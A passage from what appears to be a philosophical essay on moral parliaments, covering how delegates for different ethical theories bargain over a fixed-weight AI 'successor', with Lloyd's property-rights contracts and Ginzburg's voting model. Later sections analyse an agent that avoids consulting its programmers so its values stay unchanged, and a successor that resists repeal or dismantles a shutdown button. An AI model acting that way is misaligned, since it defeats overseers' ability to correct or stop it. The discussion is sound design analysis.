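The delegates' bet is much more dangerous for both of them when returns don't diminish. Suppose the second case is unchanged except that each delegate's utility equals their side's share of the budget. Before any evidence, a budget spent on people scores 0.8 and one spent on insects scores 0.16, so people get all of it. After proof of sentience, both score 0.16, so the successor has no reason to prefer any split.

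If the human delegate had started with a 19 percent prior that insects are sentient, instead of 20 percent, the delegate's effective weight after the proof would be 0.152 and insects would get the whole budget. With a 21 percent prior, the weight would be 0.168 and people would keep the whole budget, so insects would get nothing because the delegate had been slightly more willing to believe they were sentient.

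This follows from settling bets correctly, since the delegate with a prior of 21 percent made a better forecast. But no designer could defend a choice between 19 and 21 percent. The difference could easily come from how somebody rounded a number or which review article a model had read.

The successor could also change its spending suddenly. With a prior of 19 percent, the human delegate would keep the entire budget through three independent positive results, then lose all of it after the fourth. No amount of evidence about sentience would change the allocation if the prior were 21 percent. After the first three experiments, an observer could not tell from the successor's spending which of the two priors it was using.

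### Contracts the delegates would sign today

The philosopher Harry Lloyd, one of Kaczmarek's co-authors, thinks Dai found a real problem with moral parliaments. If delegates must keep every bargain, a person who now knows better can still be bound by bargains based on old evidence. Lloyd proposes binding the person only to the contracts the delegates would have made earlier if they had known then what they know now.

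Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022) works this out in an example with two equally probable theories. The decision-maker has 100 units of a resource to spend now and a 20 percent chance of receiving another 100 later. Each theory controls half. The second theory's plans for the later units are disastrous by the first theory's standards, so the first makes a trade as insurance. Its 50 current units go to the second theory's favoured good, in return for 25.21 of the second theory's 50 later units going to its own. If the later units arrive, 75.21 of the 100 should go to the first theory's favoured good. Lloyd gets that figure by taking the midpoint of all the efficient deals that both theories would accept.

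Lloyd calls keeping this contract the Obvious Response and rejects it, arguing that the first theory shouldn't benefit from the decision-maker having once had incomplete evidence. Under the Nonobvious Response, the decision-maker asks what the theories would have agreed to if they had known from the start that the money would arrive. The second theory would have been certain to pay, rather than having a one in five chance of paying, so it would have promised much less. Only 55.04 units then go to the first theory's favoured good.

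Applying this to the first insect case removes the bet. A human delegate who knew that insects were sentient would never have promised them the whole budget, because there would have been no chance of getting anything in return. Each side would have kept its own share, so insects would get 20 percent, as they would in the second case once both delegates knew that insects were sentient. Lloyd gives every theory the probabilities that the decision-maker's evidence best supports, so the delegates wouldn't have had different priors to bet on.

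Lloyd treats changes in moral credence in the same way. Each theory's share in every past decision depends on how probable the theory seems now, so promises made to a theory when it seemed more probable don't bind a decision-maker who has since largely rejected it. If the proof of insect sentience also raised someone's credence in theories that give animals moral weight from 20 to 40 percent, insects would get 40 percent of the budget. A successor with fixed weights can't make that change.

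The rule still allows trades that don't rely on surprises. In another of Lloyd's examples, two equally probable theories each control half of 100 units now and half of another 100 later. One cares mainly about a good that can be bought only now, and the other about a good available only later. If the first theory controls all the units now and the second controls all of them later, both get 1,100 instead of 750. New evidence about the world doesn't undo this contract, because neither theory was betting on what the evidence would be.

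But the rule makes insurance nearly worthless. If an insurer had to honour only the contracts it would have signed knowing which houses would burn down, it would never pay for a fire. Lloyd's theories trade anyway because the model stipulates that they expect contracts about later choices to be rigorously enforced, but each later choice gets a new model, with new evidence and new contracts. It is easy to give imaginary delegates this expectation, just as Newberry and Ord's delegates falsely believe in a lottery. An animal delegate inside a working AI could see that the promise would lapse on the day insects proved sentient, so it wouldn't give up a fifth of the budget for it.

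### Dai's answer

In a comment below the 2014 essay, Dai had already considered the drawback of giving up such trades. The puzzle had made Dai more sceptical of moral parliaments, but Dai also saw that a person whose moral theories can't trade will probably end up choosing one option when every theory rates some other option at least as highly.

In the insect bet, for example, keeping the bet is worth 0.90 to one delegate and 10 to the other, given the beliefs they share at the start. Lloyd's rule would give them the 80/20 split whatever the evidence, which is worth 0.80 and 2.18. Both delegates would vote for a binding bet over Lloyd's rule, and a successor with suitable fixed weights would give them one.

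Lloyd's objection seems strongest when the old evidence was faulty. If the delegates put insect sentience at 10 percent only because someone had misread a study, the human delegate has a fair complaint about having to honor the bet. But insects can prove sentient even when 10 percent was a sound estimate. A designer who wanted to protect people from that outcome would have to stop the delegates from making the bet, or override it afterwards, because the delegates have no reason to vote for the protection.

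Dai's original question was harder because Dai's delegates had never made a deal. Dai asked whether to act as though they had, by following the plan that would have looked best before the evidence came in. Dai knew of no specific argument against doing so, but found the conclusion counterintuitive and thought the decision theory behind it might be wrong. In the later essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai repeated the argument and granted that a total utilitarian might not accept it.

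A parliament that votes before the research is done can make a real bet. One that starts work afterwards would have to imagine the bet and choose a date from which to imagine it. If it chooses a time when insect sentience had a probability of 10 percent, its delegates would have bet the whole budget, so it should now give everything to insects. If it chooses a time when the probability was 30 percent, the human delegate would have refused that bet, expecting only 0.70 from it, and would have insisted on keeping at least a third of the budget for people.

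## Reasons a delegate could vote against the successor

A delegate could vote against the successor even if they expect more from it than from the fallback. The most obvious reason is that people change their minds about morality, and a maximizer with fixed weights can't adjust to those changes unless its designers have specified how.

### When credences in the theories change

A comment below Dai's 2014 essay compares taking decisions one at a time with settling everything at once. Settling everything at once would allow more trades, but it doesn't seem able to account for someone later learning more about ethics. The commenter guessed that it was still the better option. The delegates could bargain over policies that specify what to do for each way the credences might change, with each possibility weighted by its probability, though the commenter admitted that this would be even messier.

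A branch might give animals 70 percent of the budget if credence in the animal theory rises to 70 percent. The earlier example can show whether sitting delegates would agree to this. In it, a moral inquiry would either raise the animal theory from 40 seats to 70 or cut it to 20, and each delegate's utility is the square root of their cause's share. This time, the inquiry will go ahead whatever the delegates want.

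| Delegate | Expects if shares follow the inquiry | Expects if shares stay at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, shared beliefs | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Animal, shared beliefs | 0.603 | 0.632 |
| Human, assuming their theory is correct | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| Animal, assuming their theory is correct | 0.720 | 0.632 |

If the delegates shared the same beliefs, both would vote against the branches. They would also have an extra reason to vote for a successor with fixed weights, because it would insure them against losing seats. The person who set up the parliament would be worse off, since the AI would go on serving moral views they had abandoned.

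If each delegate assumes that their own theory is correct, both want the successor to have branches that depend on the inquiry's result, and would vote against a successor without them. A Pareto-optimal successor for these delegates would include something similar anyway, because it would give more weight to whichever delegate had better predicted that result. So a designer who wants the successor to keep learning about morality has good reason to make each delegate assume that their own theory is correct.

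A theory that nobody has thought of yet has no delegate, and the sitting delegates would gain nothing by reserving part of the budget for it. The designer would have to insist on that reservation.

### A successor that avoids moral arguments

Even if the delegates agreed on the branches, the successor might try to avoid triggering them. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent assigns equal probability to cakes and deaths being what it ought to value, and it can ask its programmers before it acts.

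If the agent asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. By its present, evenly divided values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, so asking has an expected value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. A successor that judged its future decisions by its present weights could avoid consulting philosophers for the same reason.

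The agent could instead judge each outcome by the values it would hold when that outcome occurred. Asking would then be worth 1 if the answer was cake and 3 if it was death, for an average of 2, so the agent would ask. But if the agent can already predict that the answer will be cake, asking is worth only 1 and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it would not ask.

Armstrong proposes a further condition, "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that whatever the agent does, its expected future credence in each set of values must equal its present credence. An agent that knew the programmers would say "cake" would then already value cake. The condition also has to hold given any particular fact. Otherwise, an agent that didn't yet know whether cakes or deaths were easier to produce might avoid learning that the harder option was the right one. Armstrong says it isn't clear how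 to design an agent that meets all these conditions.

A cruder design compensates the agent when its values change. It subtracts what the agent expects to achieve by its new values and adds what it would have expected to achieve by the old ones if they had stayed. The agent then has no reason to prevent the change or to bring it about. But it would sacrifice anything it might value later for the slightest gain now. For example, a successor whose weights were due to shift toward animals in January might spend all of next year's animal shelter budget in December for a tiny improvement in hospitals.

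### How Lloyd's contracts change with credences

Lloyd's property-rights theory handles moral learning by revising the delegates' contracts, without their consent, as if the present credences had always held. Lloyd thinks the "dead hand" of past credences shouldn't govern anyone.

In Lloyd's example of a trade across time, the second of two equally probable theories gives up its half of 100 early units in return for all 100 later units going to its favoured good. Suppose credence in the second theory falls to 20 percent before the later units arrive. If credence had been 20 percent all along, the theory would have had only 20 early units to trade. By Lloyd's midpoint method, about 66 of the later units would go to its favoured good. If credence fell to zero, none would, even though the theory had already given up its 50 early units.

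A delegate who expected this would be reluctant to make concessions first and might ask for concessions in return sooner. Lloyd does give some protection to theories that are waiting for their half of a contract. If the decision-maker wrongly ignores the first half, the second half still holds, because the first theory has at least determined what the decision-maker ought to have done. A delegate inside a working AI would probably want the resources as well.

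### Voting before or after the evidence

Delegates may be able to agree only while nobody knows who will win. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) models a committee of two factions that must both approve a project. In one example, two regions would split the cost of a railway equally. If they build it, a firm will open a factory in one of them, and only that region will benefit. The firm will announce its choice at an unknown date.

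If the factory is worth 1 to the region that gets it and the railway costs each region 0.3, each region votes for the railway only if it has at least a 30 percent chance of getting the factory. Both therefore vote for it only while the first region's chance is between 30 and 70 percent. Once the firm announces its choice, the losing region blocks the railway forever.

The insect bet, which gives the whole budget to insects if they are sentient and to people if they aren't, has a similar range. Compared with an 80/20 split, the human delegate gains if the probability of sentience is below 20 percent, and the animal delegate gains if it is above about 0.25 percent. At 10 percent, both would vote for the bet. A single finding with a likelihood ratio above 2.25 would turn the human delegate against it. A negative finding would turn the animal delegate against it only if its likelihood ratio were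 below about 1/44.

Unlike the factions in Ginzburg's model, the delegates could respond to new evidence by changing the terms, for example by guaranteeing people a share of the budget. Proof would end all such bargaining, because one side would then have nothing to gain from any bet. The delegates could still agree on a successor that benefited both in other ways, for example by funding a rabies vaccine they both liked.

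A faction may prefer to wait even when both factions would gain from going ahead. In Ginzburg's model, news that favours one faction tends to arrive sooner than news that favours the other, so the first faction's prospects worsen as time passes without news. It votes for the project as long as it expects to gain. The second faction's prospects improve over the same period, so it may delay until the first is about to withdraw its support. If the news arrives during the delay, the project is lost.

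Delay can make a worse project more likely to pass. In one of Ginzburg's illustrations, the factions approve the project immediately if it costs each of them less than about 7 percent of the prize. If it costs a quarter of the prize, the chance of approval is 46 percent. If it costs half, the chance rises to 77 percent, even though neither faction then expects to gain anything. The higher cost makes the first faction withdraw sooner, so the second can't wait as long for news. Delegates who delayed might likewise find it easier to agree on a wasteful successor than on a good one.

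Ginzburg finds that a deadline often raises the factions' combined welfare and that a compulsory waiting period never does. That suggests holding the vote before the main insect experiments begin. But the committee in the model learns only who will win, while a parliament that waits may also discover faults in the successor's design. Ginzburg contrasts the model with earlier ones in which free information always helps, because all members would agree once they knew the facts. Learning about design faults that would harm every delegate is closer to those earlier models. A designer could use both results by having the delegates commit to the terms early and installing the successor only after it passes tests that reveal nothing about insects.

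### Delegates with no utilities to add up

A weighted sum can't include a theory that has no utilities. The bargaining approach that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt studied assumes that every theory ranks gambles by expected utility. Lloyd considers this a serious drawback, because the approach doesn't apply to anyone who has even slight credence in a theory that doesn't rank gambles this way.

Some theories, for example, are especially averse to risk and might rate a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 below a guaranteed outcome worth 4. Two delegates with this aversion would both choose a rabies vaccine worth only 4 to each of them over a coin toss between the hospital and the shelter. No weighted sum would select the vaccine, so they would vote for a simple rule that funds it rather than for a coin toss between two maximizers.

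Lloyd's own bargaining method needs only the delegates' rankings of the efficient deals that nobody ranks below the fallback. Each delegate scores a deal by the fraction of these deals, including the deal itself, that they like no better than it. The method picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three delegates rank three possible successors as X, Y, Z; as Z, Y, X; and as Y, X, Z. X and Z each have a lowest score of one third because at least one delegate ranks them last. The parliament chooses Y, whose lowest score is two thirds because every delegate ranks it first or second.

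This method lets delegates without utilities help choose a successor, but it doesn't give a maximizer a way to value new options on their behalf. The designer could represent an absolute prohibition, such as Kira's rule against pork, as a penalty. But a large enough penalty would outweigh everything else, and a small one would let the successor serve pork whenever the other theories gained enough. The penalty might also misrepresent the theory. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, whom Lloyd discusses, argues that moral prohibitions apply mainly to intentional acts and that risk changes what kind of act someone performs. On this view, a 1 percent risk of serving pork isn't one hundredth as wrong as serving it.

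A better answer may be to make the prohibition a constraint on the successor, which the delegate gets by giving up influence over everything else. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines a person with 40 percent credence in a theory that strongly condemns eating factory-farmed meat and 60 percent in a utilitarian theory that permits it. A bargain between the theories might have the person give up meat but do more charity work than they otherwise would. A successor could likewise obey a rule against pork and maximize the other delegates' weighted sum within that limit. Requiring this trade would stop the delegate for a theory with 1 percent credence from getting a ban on everything that kills insects.

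Some delegations may be too small to get a deal. Plant describes two sides, one that wants to save lives and another that wants a smaller population. With equal resources, both would do better by funding poverty relief than by cancelling out each other's work. But if the first side had £1,000 and the second had £1, the first might prefer to save lives and let the second undo a little of that work.

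Other theories may have no preference about the deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved for his dream car and could instead donate the money to save a child's life. A demanding utilitarian theory requires him to donate, while common-sense morality permits either choice. The utilitarian representative has nothing to offer the common-sense one, who is indifferent between agreeing and refusing. If a parliament requires unanimity, it needs a rule on whether indifference counts as consent.

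A delegate might also value the debate itself. If the delegate's theory gives debate a limited value, the successor could keep the delegates as advisers and set aside resources for them to continue debating. But if, under the theory, no decision is legitimate unless the delegates debated it, no amount of resources will win that delegate's vote.

### Holding out for better weights

Under a unanimity rule, any delegate could veto a deal they would otherwise accept in order to demand better terms. In the hospital budget case with 90 percent credence in the human theory, the Nash bargain from the lottery gives the animal delegate 0.289 a year, compared with 0.1 if the parliament carries on. The animal delegate might demand 0.4, which would leave the human delegate with about 0.917, still more than the 0.9 they would get from the lottery.

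The animal delegate loses 0.189 for each year of delay, but would gain an extra 0.111 in every later year if it won better terms. If the successor will run until a date 20 years away, the delegate could wait more than seven years for those terms and still gain overall. If the date were two years away, it could wait only about nine months. A permanent successor therefore gives delegates the strongest reason to hold out. The human delegate can hold out too, and while both do, neither gets more than the fallback.

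A designer could prevent this by setting the weights with a formula and allowing a single yes-or-no vote. The animal delegate would then accept 0.289, since refusing would leave them with 0.1. This works only if the delegates believe the designer won't make a better offer if they vote no.

Another way to stop hold-outs is to let some delegates install a successor without the others' consent. With plurality voting, a bare majority could install a maximizer that served only its own theory. Proportional chances voting is meant to prevent such domination, but the results could be worse if the parliament actually drew lots on this motion. If a delegation with one seat in a hundred proposed its own maximizer every day and everyone else voted to keep the parliament, the delegation would have a better than even chance of taking permanent control within ten weeks.

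Ginzburg notes that if one faction can approve the project alone, the model reduces to one party deciding how long to experiment. A majority with that power could wait until researchers had settled whether insects are sentient, then adopt the project only if the answer favored it.

A compromise rule would let a majority install a successor only if every dissenter got at least their fallback. In the hospital example, the human delegate would then choose a successor that gave the animal delegate exactly 0.1 and the human delegate about 0.995. No delegate would lose or be able to hold out for more, but the majority would take all the gains. Someone would also have to estimate each dissenter's fallback, and the majority would want that estimate to be low.

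### Mistakes that nobody can repeal

A delegate may like the agreed weights but fear that the designer has misstated their theory. Suppose such a mistake would leave the delegate with nothing in every future year. With the Nash weights for the hospital budget, the animal delegate would accept up to about a 65 percent chance of a mistake, because they get so little from the parliament. The larger delegation may be more cautious. The human delegate already expects 0.9 from the parliament and only 0.957 from the successor, so they would vote no if the chance of a mistake were above about 6 percent.

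A repeal clause could change that vote. If the delegates were planning for 20 years and could notice a mistake and restore the parliament after one year, the human delegate would accept up to about a 56 percent chance of error. But the clause has to distinguish a mistake from a lost bet. If any delegate could repeal the successor before it spent the budget, the human delegate would do so if insects proved sentient and the animal delegate would do so if they did not, so neither could rely on the bet.

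The table shows how several rules would affect the insect bet. It assumes that without the bet the delegates divide the budget 80/20.

| Rule | Human delegate expects | Animal delegate expects | Mistakes the delegates could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent successor | 0.90 | 10 | None |
| No successor allowed | 0.80 | 2.18 | Any they can agree to fix at a later vote |
| Any delegate can repeal it | 0.80 | 2.18 | Any that a delegate notices |
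| All delegates must agree to repeal it | 0.90 | 10 | Only those that harm everyone |
| It expires before the research ends | 0.80 | 2.18 | Any, but only after it expires |
| It expires after spending the budget | 0.90 | 10 | Any that still matter by then |

Banning successors gives up the most, because it also rules out agreements unrelated to insects. It would be hard to enforce too. The delegates could get much the same result by adopting a permanent spending rule or changing how they vote, so the ban would have to cover every agreement they couldn't later undo. Allowing any delegate to repeal the successor gives up less, because the parliament would keep every arrangement that all the delegates still liked. Requiring everyone to agree to a repeal preserves the bets, but a delegate who gained from another's misfortune could block it.

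The designer could instead let an outside auditor repeal the successor if it had misrecorded a theory, but not if new facts about insects had made a delegate regret the deal. This would keep the insect bet while correcting mistakes that harmed only one delegate. However, the auditor would have to reliably distinguish recording errors from regret, and the delegates would have to trust the auditor more than they trust each other.

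The successor might resist repeal, since an ordinary maximizer would usually expect to achieve less of its objective once the parliament returned. Armstrong describes a way to make an agent indifferent to a shutdown button. A random event occasionally blocks the button's signal, and the designer adjusts the agent's utilities so that it values both results of that event equally. The agent then has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to protect the button and might dismantle it for raw materials. The people relying on a repeal clause would therefore have to guard the button themselves.

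An expiry date avoids the need to decide whether something was a mistake. It also reduces the reward for holding out and lets the designer reassign seats when the term ends, including seats for new theories. But delegates can't rely on any bargain whose second half falls after that date. Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should repeal its policies. Kaczmarek and colleagues would let delegates bargain only over plans that the agent can decide on, which suggests limiting the successor's term to the period over which the AI can plan. The designer would need to set the date before the delegates met, because delegates with shared beliefs who feared losing seats would vote for the longest term available.
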